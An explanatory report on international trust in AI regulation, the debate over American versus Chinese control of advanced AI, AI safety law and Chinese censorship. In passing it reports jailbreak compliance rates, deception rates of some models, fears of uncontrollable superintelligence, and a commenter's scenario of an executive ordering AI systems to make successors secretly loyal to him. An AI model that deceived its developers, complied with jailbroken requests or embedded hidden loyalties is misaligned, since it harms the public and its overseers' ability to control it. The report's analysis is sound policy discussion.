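| Median share who trust each to regulate AI | China | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, all 25 countries | 27% | 37% | 53% |
| 2025, the 16 high-income countries | 22% | 36% | 54% |
| 2025, the nine middle-income countries | 39% | 50% | 42% |
| 2026, 12 places, mostly middle-income | 43% | 35% | 34% |

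China's median was already 39% in the middle-income countries in 2025, so most of its apparent gain comes from surveying different people. The American figure could have fallen because opinion of the United States worsened in many countries during the year, or because Pew surveyed different countries. The nine surveyed in 2025 included Nigeria, India and Kenya, where at least 62% trusted the United States on AI. The 12 places surveyed in 2026 included Pakistan, Malaysia and the Palestinian territories, where few people like the United States. Pew would have to survey the same countries again to measure a trend.

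Medians can also mislead within a single year. Across the nine middle-income countries surveyed in 2025, the median for the United States was 11 points higher than the median for China. But China scored higher in five of them (Argentina, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa and Turkey), and the United States had a large lead only in India. The two medians come from different countries, so the gap between them does not describe opinion in any one country.

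Low trust can also reflect uncertainty rather than distrust. In Argentina, 31% trusted the EU to regulate AI in 2025 and 35% did not, but 34% were unsure, presumably because many of them had never thought about European regulation. In 2026, 76% of Sri Lankans who had heard a lot about AI trusted the EU to regulate it, compared with 44% of those who had heard less. Pew notes that where it sees this pattern, people who know less about AI are usually more likely to say they are not sure.

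Most people would rather rely on their own government than on any foreign one. In 2025, a median of 55% trusted their own country, ranging from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. In half of the 12 places Pew surveyed in 2026, people trusted their own country more than China, the United States or the EU.

In Pew's data, 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. Greeks, Argentines, Brazilians, Italians and the Japanese all trusted their own governments less than Americans did. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a different survey, in which only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI, the lowest share of any country surveyed and well below the average of 54%. That survey covered a different set of countries and asked whether governments would regulate AI "responsibly" rather than "effectively".

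In a March 2025 Pew survey, 13% of Americans trusted China to regulate AI and 76% did not. More than a year later, 36% of Americans told Pew that China was more advanced in AI. The surveys used different samples, but the gap between 13% and 36% is wide enough to suggest that many Americans who are impressed by Chinese AI would not want China to regulate it.

### Does trust follow liking?

Most people in any country cannot describe how China or the United States regulates AI, so their trust in each country may depend mostly on whether they like it. Pew's general questions can be used to check this.

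Pew has surveyed the same 20 countries every year since 2023, and the results show a real trend. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median share with a favourable view of the United States fell from 58% to 36% in three years, while the share with a favourable view of China rose from 32% to 46%. In Canada, favourable views of the United States fell from 57% to 33% and those of China rose from 14% to 44%. Of the 36 countries in the 2026 survey, 25 now see China more positively than the United States (Pew Research Center, 2026). China had not come out ahead like this before in some 20 years of Pew's international polls, according to Axios' *China surpasses U.S. in global favorability, poll finds* (2026).

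All 12 places where Pew asked about trust on AI in 2026 are among those 36, so the two sets of answers can be put side by side:

| Place | Favourable to US | Favourable to China | China's lead (points) | Trusted more to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 15% | 90% | +75 | China |
| Malaysia | 19% | 75% | +56 | China |
| West Bank and East Jerusalem | 9% | 57% | +48 | China |
| Singapore | 34% | 73% | +39 | China and the EU |
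| Thailand | 36% | 69% | +33 | All three about equal |
| Sri Lanka | 42% | 72% | +30 | China |
| Bangladesh | 26% | 56% | +30 | China |
| Chile | 37% | 49% | +12 | All three about equal |
| Peru | 51% | 61% | +10 | US and China about equal |
| Colombia | 60% | 63% | +3 | US and China about equal |
| Ghana | 68% | 64% | −4 | US and China about equal |
| Philippines | 56% | 40% | −16 | US |

People who like China much more than the United States also trust China more on AI, and people who like the two about equally trust them about equally. Thailand is the only clear exception.

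Individuals who view a country favorably are also more likely to trust it on AI. In Peru, 57% of people with a positive view of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26% of those with a negative view. In Turkey in 2025, 57% of people who liked the United States trusted it on AI, compared with 12% of those who disliked it. Trust also varies with political leaning. In Australia in 2025, 53% of people on the right trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 15% on the left.

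Pew researcher Moira Fagan told Euronews Next that China's good image in middle-income countries probably contributes to trust in it on AI, according to *IA vai roubar empregos?* on the Portuguese news site IOL. Some people could instead come to like China because they admire its cheap AI, but this is less likely to explain most of the link, since AI is a small part of most people's picture of either country. Some people may also be trusting in general. In Nigeria, 79% trusted the United States on AI in 2025, 79% trusted China and 72% trusted the EU.

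However, much of China's popularity does not carry over to trust on AI. Across the 12 places in the table, a median of about 64% view China favourably, but a median of only 43% trust it on AI. For the United States, the two medians are nearly the same, at about 37% and 35%.

Public First's poll has a similar result for products. It measured net trust in each country's AI models, which is the share of people who trust them minus the share who distrust them. Chen reported that Japan came first with +22, the United States second with +16, and China tenth with −8. The poll included Americans but not Chinese people, which helps the American score, though Americans were only one of 15 national samples. Pew measured favourability in 13 of the same countries, and people in eight of them preferred China to the United States, so China should have scored much better if trust in AI models simply followed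 favourability.

Trusting a company's chatbot is different from trusting a government to regulate AI, and people may be thinking of privacy or censorship when they judge a chatbot. In Pew's 36 countries, a median of 39% said the American government respects its people's personal freedoms, and a median of 26% said the same of the Chinese government. This is one of the few comparisons in which the United States still leads, but its lead is shrinking. In Sweden, the share who thought the American government respects personal freedoms fell from 61% in 2021 to 27% in 2026, while the share who thought the Chinese government does rose only from 3% to 6%.

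Americans have also warmed to China. In early 2026, 27% had a favourable view of it, up from 14% in 2023, according to the Oregon television station KTVZ. On a scale from 0 to 100, they now rate China 37 on average, up from 28 in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Social media and democracy around the world*. If trust in China on AI rises as views of the country improve in the United States too, the share of Americans who trust it to regulate AI may already be higher than the 13% recorded in 2025.

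## Would powerful AI be safer under American or Chinese control?

Many people who want the United States to lead in AI assume that powerful AI would be safer in American hands. In April 2025, Tomás B. asked in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* ("USG" is the US government) whether anyone had written a justification for this assumption. He is a citizen of neither country and did not find it obvious that he should cheer for either.

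He posted the question on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the dangers of AI, where it drew 87 comments. Other writers have debated it there and on the EA Forum, a site for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. These posts are useful because the writers explain their reasoning and answer objections, but they don't show what the public thinks. The participants are a small, well-read, English-speaking group who worry far more than most people that AI could end human life. Chinese citizens would also find it hard to hold the same debate at home. One reader of an earlier EA Forum discussion, *What are the arguments that support China building AGI*, asked whether anybody could argue on a Chinese forum that the United States was the better steward of global safety.

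### Five premises

Two of the best-known cases for an American lead come from people with money at stake. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the book-length manuscript *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. According to Lawfare, he was raising money at the time for an investment fund based on its thesis. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he writes that "the free world must prevail over the authoritarian powers in this race." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with Chinese companies, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the CCP has "hands down the clearest path to the AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare". Their financial interests don't make these arguments wrong, but they are a reason to check them carefully.

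Neither author lists his premises. The conclusion that the United States should hurry to stay ahead needs five:

1. People can control advanced AI.
2. Whoever controls it first gains a lasting advantage over everyone else.
3. American control would stay more accountable than Chinese control.
4. Faster American development makes Chinese control less likely.
5. The gain is worth the extra danger that haste creates.

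If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33% (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This is a rough guide, because most of the premises can be partly true. For example, an advantage that lasted ten years would still be a reason to care who wins.

### Can people control it?

Tomás B. doubts that anyone will be able to control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work, but he assumed for the sake of argument that someone could. If he is right to doubt it, the builder's nationality matters much less. The commenter Vladimir_Nesov expects roughly the same range of outcomes whichever country starts the final burst of progress, because the science of controlling such systems is immature and nobody is willing to wait for it to improve.

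Even an obedient system might not preserve its makers' politics. Another commenter, Mitchell_Porter, points out that the Communist Manifesto and the Federalist Papers both predate any idea of an agent with godlike power. An AI that tried to follow either tradition would have to reinterpret it for conditions its founders never considered, and the result might depend more on how the AI reasons than on where it was built.

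Aschenbrenner does not think control will be easy. He thinks developers may have to pause for six months in the middle of an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. This is one of his main reasons for wanting a lead, because a country that is far ahead can stop without losing its lead. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (OscarD, 2025) similarly argues that a three-month pause is more feasible for a country a year ahead than for one a month ahead. The difficulty of control is also a reason not to gain a lead by cutting corners.

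"American control" is also vague. In the United States, a private company will probably build the first powerful AI, so the person giving it orders could be a president, a general or a chief executive. The commenter uugr asked whether an AI's values would reflect the national interest at all, or just the values of the half-dozen people in the room at the decisive moment.

### Would the winner stay ahead?

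Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, because automated scientists would do decades of military research in a few years. He also thinks even nuclear weapons might not protect the side that is behind, if better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable its missiles.

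Amodei adds that each generation of AI can help design the next, so the leader's advantage may keep growing. A country without comparable AI would be constantly outsmarted, in a contest he compares to "a war between humans and mice".

The Gulf War is an imperfect comparison, since the coalition already had its weapons and trained crews. A country with a superintelligence would first have to build the drones and interceptors that the AI designed, and China has more factories than the United States. Aschenbrenner expects AI to automate manufacturing, but building robot factories would take time, and a rival could use that time to copy or steal the technology, or to attack.

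In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that a country that reaches AGI a year or two before its rival gains little lasting advantage if it then lets the rival catch up. To keep its lead, it would have to stop the rival by sabotage, threats or force, or persuade it to accept limits.

Aschenbrenner would have the United States offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win the race. The United States would promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. To accept, China's leaders would have to believe that they had lost and that the United States would keep promises nobody could enforce. They might prefer to strike first, and Aschenbrenner himself calls the incentives for a first strike "tremendous". OscarD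 can't tell whether a large American lead would make war more or less likely, because the weaker side might either give up or become desperate.

The plan also needs a bigger lead than the United States seems to have. Aschenbrenner wants about two years and thinks two months would leave no margin for safety. Most current estimates of the US lead are between three and nine months.

Anthropic's official position is more cautious than its chief executive's essay. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months. It objects to the word "race" because the word suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, and it describes a continuing contest instead. If that is right, falling behind for a year would be serious but not final, and there would be less reason to take extreme risks to prevent it.

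### Who could restrain the controller?

In the highest-rated reply to Tomás B., Erich_Grunewald argued that Americans have more ways to restrain whoever controls AI, since voters, judges, reporters and nonprofits could all resist a reckless project or an attempt to seize power. He also expects a Chinese project to be more secretive, so the world would be less likely to hear of its mistakes.

Powerful AI could make a dictatorship much harder to remove. Autocrats today need soldiers, police officers and censors to carry out their orders, and these people sometimes refuse. Amodei fears that AI could do their work and never refuse. Aschenbrenner imagines robotic police loyal to one leader and lie detectors that find every dissident, which would rule out coups and revolts. He says he favours democracy because he does not know what the right values are and wants a system that can correct its errors.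 This is close to Popper's argument that people need a way to remove bad rulers. The argument would hold even if the Chinese government were currently more competent than the American one.

The party's record supports the concern. From 2017, authorities in Xinjiang held a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps without trial, according to widely cited estimates. They used facial recognition, biometric data and phone surveillance to watch those outside. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that these abuses may amount to crimes against humanity. Beijing imposed a national security law in Hong Kong in 2020. Courts there then jailed 45 opposition politicians and activists in a single case, and the largest pro-democracy newspaper closed. China says the camps were for vocational training and the law restored order.

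Some forum members think these facts carry less weight than they seem to. Tomás B. wrote that the party had committed far larger crimes than the American government in living memory, but had changed greatly since its worst period. A commenter on another post noted that the United States imprisons about five times as large a share of its people as China, but conceded after some argument that this was a weak measure of repression. The official Chinese figure would also leave out people held in camps without trial.

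OscarD writes as a near-utilitarian, judging outcomes by how well lives go, and considers a long-term future with trillions of people. He suggests that a party nobody could overthrow might have less reason to police speech, and that average welfare might be fairly high. But he notes that entrenched regimes have rarely relaxed their control. His main worry is that China would stop making moral progress. Over the past few centuries, people have come to give more weight to the interests of peasants, women, minorities and animals, and he thinks open societies are better at producing such changes. He blames the party rather than Chinese culture, since Taiwan shares much of that culture and is a liberal democracy. One reader thought this view was too static, because the outlook of China's leaders has changed several times in the past century.

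The most serious objection, from the commenter sanyer, is that whoever controlled a superintelligence in the United States would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, including the courts and Congress. Another commenter, mako yass, replied that a plot would need many skilled people to join in something obviously illegal, trust one another and keep it secret. Sanyer answered that AI systems could replace those people, and that a company head could order these systems to make all later ones secretly loyal to him.

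Amodei shares part of this fear. His list of possible threats puts the CCP first, democracies with strong AI second, and AI companies fourth. He worries that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, and he would ban mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, sees at least a reasonable case that earlier American governments, as slow bureaucracies, would have kept acting democratically out of habit, though he would not have bet on their using such power for humanity's good. He thinks the case fails completely for the Trump administration. V-Dem's experts also found that Congress restrained the president far less in 2025 than before. However, Trump's term ends in January 2029, while Xi's has no fixed end.

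An American who wanted to seize power with AI would still face more obstacles than a Chinese leader, who already commands the courts, the army and the main media. But those obstacles would be effective mainly before anyone had an unbeatable system. The greater the winner's advantage, the less its constitution can restrain it. American accountability is therefore a strong argument for an American lead if AI is powerful but other people can still resist, and a weak one if AI is as all-conquering as Aschenbrenner describes.

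### People who live in neither country

American courts and elections give less protection to a Kenyan or a Brazilian, who has no vote in the United States and few rights under its constitution. Amodei objects most firmly to *domestic* mass surveillance. A Russian emigrant on LessWrong wrote that he did not want the United States to spy on him either, and complained that Americans there had told him to be more relaxed about it.

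For people like him, foreign policy matters more than domestic rights. Arjun Panickssery's *China Derangement Syndrome* separates three fears that advocates of the race often treat as one: that China might overthrow other governments, that it might become so rich and admired that others copy its system, and that it might grow too strong for anyone to overthrow the Communist Party. Panickssery considers the first fear unfounded. China has one acknowledged overseas base, in Djibouti, and one mutual-defence treaty, with North Korea, while the United States has more than 700 bases abroad. China spends 1.7% of its national income on its armed forces, half the American share, though some outside estimates are higher. It has also promised never to use nuclear weapons first.

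Panickssery adds that China has never attacked a country it does not border. His readers found exceptions, including a 15th-century Chinese fleet that fought in Sri Lanka, and pointed out that a would-be conqueror would normally start with its neighbours. The People's Republic has fought in Korea, India and Vietnam and on the Soviet border, and it claims Taiwan. Until recently it lacked the navy for distant wars, so its restraint may have reflected a lack of means. Panickssery similarly concedes that in 1895 a European could have dismissed the United States as a distant country with hardly any army, shortly before it began taking over other countries' colonies.

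The United States has used force far from home much more often than China has, including in its 2003 invasion of Iraq, which most of the world opposed. Ben, a commenter, thinks this has to do with how each country sees its own values. Many Americans believe democracy is right for everyone, whereas Chinese leaders may be content for foreigners to live differently. He prefers American values but fears they make a single power more likely to dominate the world. Another commenter, ChristianKl, draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that a belief in universal rights at least gives Americans a reason to care about strangers.

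China's modest record abroad is good evidence of what it would do with somewhat more power, but much weaker evidence of what it would do with total power, which no country has ever had. Xinjiang and Hong Kong show how the party treats people under its control who resist its authority, and a decisive advantage could put foreigners under its control too. American conduct abroad also gives foreigners reason to worry, though American voters and reporters can sometimes force a change of course, as they helped to do over Vietnam.

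### Who would share the wealth?

If AI does most of the work, the people who own it could become enormously rich while everyone else loses their wages. The commenter sammyboiz thinks China would share the gains more fairly. He argues that American working-class wages have stagnated for 50 years despite rising productivity, while the Chinese Communist Party keeps its country's capitalists under control. He considers this at least 100 times more important than free speech.

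Jackson Wagner replies that the evidence is mixed. He credits Xi with a sincere interest in equality, shown in his campaigns against poverty and corruption, but warns against assuming a party that calls itself communist will redistribute. China spends a smaller share of its national income on welfare than the United States does, and Xi has warned against "welfarism" that rewards laziness. OscarD adds that governments now need healthy, educated workers, but may lose interest in people whose labour has no value unless those people can vote them out.

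American voters could demand a share of the gains from AI, but company owners could use their great wealth to resist. China's leaders could impose redistribution on any company they liked, but nobody could force them to. Neither government has promised anything to people abroad.

### Does American speed keep China behind?

A faster American programme does not necessarily leave China further behind, because Chinese companies learn from American models. The LessWrong essay *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse if it did?* (June 3, 2026) compares the United States to a tow truck that speeds up to escape the car it is pulling. Theft is a worse form of the same problem. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that Chinese spies could easily steal American companies' methods, or even a finished model, so that rushed work could help both sides.

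The race argument also depends on safety rules slowing American AI development a lot. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that they would slow it very little, and might not slow it at all. If modest rules diverted 5% of American computing power to safety work, the 16-to-one advantage over China would still be about 15 to one. Rules that made companies guard their models better could even lengthen the lead. But a six-month pause could use up most or all of that lead if China kept going.

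The United States could also stay ahead without speeding up. Amodei's first recommendation is to stop selling chips and chip-making tools to China, which would slow China down. Even someone who badly wants an American lead can therefore favour strict safety rules at home without contradicting themselves.

Gwern raises the possibility that a loud American effort might convince China's leaders that they must race too, when they otherwise might not have. In mid-2026 they did not seem to be racing as hard as they could. The June essay points out that China, apparently to help its own chipmakers, was turning down Nvidia H200 chips that the United States had agreed to sell.

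### How much danger is haste worth?

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement is about. Suppose that the future is worth *U* if Americans control advanced AI, *C* if the Chinese government does, and nothing if people lose control of it. Hurrying lowers the probability of Chinese control by *d* and raises the probability of losing control by *r*, so the probability of American control changes by *d* − *r*. The expected value of the future changes by:

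(*d* − *r*)*U* − *dC* = *d*(*U* − *C*) − *rU*

This is positive only if *r* is less than *d*(1 − *C*/*U*).

Someone who thinks a Chinese-controlled future would be half as good as an American one should accept an extra percentage point of disaster risk only if doing so cuts the chance of Chinese control by more than two points. If the Chinese future would be 90% as good, the cut has to be more than ten points. Those who expect a permanent totalitarian state may think it no better than losing control of AI, in which case a one-point cut offsets the added risk. People who agree about every technical risk can still disagree about racing because they value a Chinese-controlled future so differently.

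The formula gives both countries the same chance of losing control of an AI they build, which may be wrong. A commenter called R S gave the example of a 15% chance of catastrophe if the United States leads and 22% if China does. An American lead would then be safer, unless the race raised the American risk to 22%. No one can reliably estimate these percentages. It is easier to compare how each country might discover that a project had become dangerous, and whether anyone could then stop it.

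### Which government would stop an unsafe project?

Victor Shih, one of the political scientists who found that promotion in the Chinese Communist Party depended on ties to top leaders, thinks the party's fear of losing power makes it cautious about AI. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2025 that China's leaders want brakes as much as they want AI. Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier close to Xi, had said at Davos that China should not go all out on AI without knowing what the brakes were. According to Shih, the party worries that someone inside or outside China will use AI to undermine it, and it will place people with the power to halt AI in every agency and company that uses it. He had not observed such a team at DeepSeek, but he is "all but certain" that somebody at its headquarters can already shut down its AI, because every major Chinese internet company has a team that can do this.

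The argument changed the mind of the June essay's author, a citizen of an American ally. The author reasons that someone who believes the party cares only about keeping power has grounds to trust it to stop an AI that nobody controls. MattJ had said something similar in reply to Tomás B., suggesting that autocrats would restrict superintelligence because they fear any rival.

But a party official with an off switch may be watching for forbidden content, which an AI quietly deceiving its developers would not produce. When Patel asked what would make the team at DeepSeek use the switch, Shih gave the example of content about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, spreading faster than censors could remove it. Patel also objected that after DeepSeek's success, the government had encouraged companies to adopt its model as fast as possible. Shih replied that the party wants both to develop AI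 quickly and to be able to stop it.

Fear of foreign rivals can also outweigh fear of the technology. GeneSmith pointed out to MattJ that the Soviet Union took great risks with its secret biological weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat.

Officials in such systems may also hide bad news, as Chinese officials did during the Great Leap Forward. According to the June essay, an official who noticed a problem might ignore it or order a superficial fix, because nobody wants to be the person who slowed the national effort. An engineer who warned the public could be punished, so safety would depend on private warnings reaching a leader who wanted to hear them.

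The American government has been less willing to step in. In 2023, thousands of people signed a letter asking for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but the companies carried on. According to the June essay, Washington will probably act only after a public outcry, which might come too late. Americans are more likely to find out that something is wrong, because employees can talk to reporters and outside researchers can publish their findings. Chinese leaders could shut a project down more quickly if they learned of the danger and were willing to act.

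### Safety rules and institutions in 2026

In April 2025, Jackson Wagner argued that China had almost no AI safety community. He asked where the country's government testing institutes and independent research groups were, which prominent Chinese scientists had warned of catastrophe, and whether any Chinese company had published a detailed safety plan.

Part of this was already out of date. Mitchell_Porter replied with a 2024 report in which Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI, and 11 main research groups. Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, had warned of an irreversible loss of human control in a 2024 *Science* article with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments. In February 2025, China presented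 a network of institutes as its counterpart to the British and American testing bodies, and that July the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing severe risks.

Chinese companies still disclose much less. According to Anthropic, an American competitor, only three of 13 leading Chinese AI developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had reported testing whether their models would help with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic also cites a test by CAISI, a US government body, which found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

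Other tests show a smaller difference or none. Ram Potham cited one by the American company Cisco in which DeepSeek's R1 blocked none of the harmful prompts, but OpenAI's GPT-4o failed to block 86% of them and Meta's Llama 3.1 failed to block 96%. The June essay found no sign that training in censorship had made Chinese models better liars. In one comparison, the Chinese model GLM-5 deceived in 14.5% of cases, while two American open-weight models did so in 47% and 59%. Those two were not the best American models. Also, a model's readiness to refuse a criminal is weak evidence of whether its makers could control a much more capable one.

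The main American companies publish frameworks that describe which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. But these promises are voluntary, so a company can weaken them. In 2026, as the June essay notes, Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train a system unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures.

California made some of these duties binding through SB 53, signed in September 2025. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and false statements about those risks are illegal. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the strictest duties apply to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both thresholds,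 according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

SB 53 also protects employees who report violations, and staff responsible for safety may report a catastrophic danger even if no one has broken the law. But a danger counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Contractors, who often do the safety testing, have no protection. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, which is a trivial sum for a business of that size. The employee can also sue. LawAI adds that the state office that receives incident reports has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour.

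There was still no federal equivalent in July 2026. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect employees and independent contractors who report a substantial danger to public safety, health or national security, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the bill could leave out some outside evaluators, as well as employees who report violations of state AI laws such as California's.

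China rewards people who report some safety hazards to the authorities, but going public is dangerous. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about what turned out to be Covid-19. An employee of a Chinese AI company who found something alarming would depend on officials taking the report seriously, because China has no independent courts or newspapers to turn to if they didn't.

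## What does Chinese censorship keep from outsiders?

If an AI project in China went badly wrong, foreigners would probably hear of it from an employee's post, a reporter or an official record. The party-state restricts all three, though it allows more information to be public than many foreigners think.

### How the system works

The government leaves most censorship to private companies. In 2020 the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, forbade platforms to carry "illegal" information and told them to "prevent and resist" information that is merely "negative". Batke and Edelson translate both lists in *I. Meatspace*, part of a study for the magazine ChinaFile. Illegal information includes anything that endangers national security, harms the nation's honour or spreads rumours that disturb the economy. Negative information includes celebrity gossip and improper comments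 on tragedies. Companies have reason to delete too much, because officials rarely explain where the limits are and the regulator can fine or close a platform that deletes too little. The head of one video site received a 42-month prison sentence because the site carried too much pornography.

According to New Books Network's *Margaret E. Roberts, "Censored"*, the political scientist Margaret Roberts sorts censorship methods into fear, friction and flooding. Fear means threatening people with punishment. Platforms must register users under their real names, and anyone who creates a chat group is responsible for what its members post. Police may invite an offender "to tea", which can mean hours of questioning. One programmer had to pay more than a million yuan for using software to get around the blocks on foreign sites. Most people who break the rules never hear from the police. Batke and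 Edelson compare the rules to a speed limit that most drivers exceed slightly. Nobody knows whom the police will stop, so people avoid going far over the limit, and much of the censorship is self-censorship.

Friction makes information harder to reach. The "Great Firewall" blocks many foreign websites, platforms delete posts, and search engines push some results down the list. A determined person can get past most of this, but few people bother. Flooding means publishing so much other material that people overlook the unwelcome news. Some of this material comes from government employees who pose as ordinary commenters.

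Roberts told Farrell, in *China is weaponizing online distraction*, that friction and flooding work because internet users are impatient and often don't notice them. Obvious censorship can backfire. When the government blocked Instagram, many people learned to bypass the firewall for the first time. Friction is also less effective in a crisis, when people want news badly enough to look for it, according to Stanford REAP's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*.

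Foreigners face some of the same barriers when they try to use Chinese apps. Batke and Edelson cite a 2024 study in which 75% of Chinese social media apps applied real-name rules to foreign users, which kept many of those users from logging in.

### Why criticism often survives

In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) tested whether Chinese censors delete whatever makes the government look bad, as many people assume. They collected 3.7 million posts on 85 topics from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011 and analysed a random sample of 127,283. Their computers copied posts before the censors reached them, then checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared.

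Censors removed about 13% of all posts, usually within a day. The researchers then identified the event behind each of 87 sudden bursts of discussion. When the event was a protest, or involved people who had organised protests before, the share of posts deleted rose by an average of 27 percentage points during the burst. The share fell slightly when the event was a new policy or ordinary news.

Whether a post attacked or praised the government made no measurable difference to whether censors deleted it. They deleted about 80% of both kinds during three events linked to collective action, and about 10% of both kinds in discussions of the one-child policy, corruption and food prices. They left up a post calling a city government shameless and greedy, but removed one that praised official compensation for demolished homes, because it was about a man who had bombed government buildings over a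 demolition. They also deleted a false rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation, which was not political but had sent crowds to the shops. One exception was criticism of the censors themselves, which they deleted all year round.

The 2011 data left out posts that software had blocked before publication. To include such posts, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) ran an experiment, reported in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*. They opened accounts on 100 Chinese sites, had Chinese speakers write 1,200 posts, and randomly assigned which kind of post each account submitted. Posts about protests and similar events were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to disappear than posts about other news. Whether a post supported the government again made no clear difference. Software on 66 of the sites held back at least some posts for review, and 63% of those posts never appeared. But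 the software relied on crude keyword matching and caught slightly more posts that favoured the government than posts that opposed it, so accurate censorship depended mostly on human censors.

The researchers also set up their own social media site, closed to the public, and asked their software supplier how to keep it within the rules. The supplier's staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users.

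King and colleagues think the leadership tolerates complaints partly because they reveal which local officials are failing. Those officials would rather hide the complaints. Batke and Edelson describe local censorship staff who have no power over the big platforms, so they press the public "report" button on each unwelcome post and ask their families to do the same.

Later research has complicated this finding. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, pointed out that many critical posts in the 2011 data appeared while the government was asking the public to comment on its proposals. The way officials treat criticism they have invited is poor evidence of how they treat other criticism, and Gueorguiev and Malesky recommend a more cautious version of the original claim. Citizen Lab's *Politics, Rumors, and Ambiguity* (2015) found that censors did delete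 news about corruption and government policy on the messaging app WeChat. Censorship has also expanded to new targets. Index on Censorship describes a campaign by the regulator against posts that spread panic or exaggerate negative feelings, in which three well-known influencers lost their platforms.

The censors also do not fully control what they care about most, collective action. *Social Media and Collective Action in China* (Qin, Strömberg and Wu, 2024) used 13.2 billion short posts from 2009 to 2017 and found that social media still helped protests and strikes spread from city to city.

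An outsider who reads Chinese can find plenty of real complaints online, but those complaints are a poor guide to what people leave unsaid. King and colleagues could not measure self-censorship, and they suspected that they had missed the conversations the government cared about most. The fear that leads people to censor themselves can also lead them to give false answers in surveys.

### Fewer foreign reporters

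Foreign correspondents can ask about things that Chinese newspapers may not print, but few American correspondents remain in China. In early 2020 China expelled three *Wall Street Journal* reporters over a headline they had not written. The United States then cut the number of Chinese citizens allowed to work there for five Chinese state-run news organisations from 160 to 100, and China expelled about a dozen more American journalists.

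In February 2026 China expelled Vivian Wang of the *New York Times*, according to The Wire China. The newspaper had invited Taiwan's president to speak at an event that Wang had no part in. *China* (2026), a report by the news agencies SDA and DPA, notes that China's foreign ministry later said she had broken the rules on interviews. By May, the *Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post* had two correspondents in China between them. No American outlet had obtained a new long-term journalist visa since 2022.

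American policy has made the dispute worse. In July 2026 the Trump administration shortened visas for foreign journalists. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to protect lawful rights, interests of Chinese journalists* (2026) quotes a Chinese spokesperson who called the treatment of Chinese reporters discriminatory and threatened to retaliate. The effects on public knowledge are unequal, however, because Americans do not depend on Chinese reporters to learn what their own government is doing.

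Foreign correspondents who remain in China describe steady pressure. The Foreign Correspondents' Club of China's *Media Freedoms Report 2025* (2026) draws on replies from 89 correspondents. Of these, 64% said police or other officials had obstructed them, and 77% said sources had declined interviews because the sources were not allowed to speak to foreign media. Almost half said that new subjects had become sensitive in the past year, including emerging technologies. Correspondents with complaints may have been more likely to reply, but that is unlikely to explain figures this high.

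Any loss to readers abroad is harder to show. The researchers Matt DeButts and Jennifer Pan compared more than 32,000 English-language news stories about China from before and after the 2020 expulsions, which removed about half of the three newspapers' staff there. Stanford SCCEI's *Does Expelling Foreign Journalists Change News Coverage of China?* reports that they found no significant change in the number of stories, their tone, the variety of sources or the share that began with a government announcement. The newspapers shared more bylines and probably relied more on freelancers and Chinese assistants.

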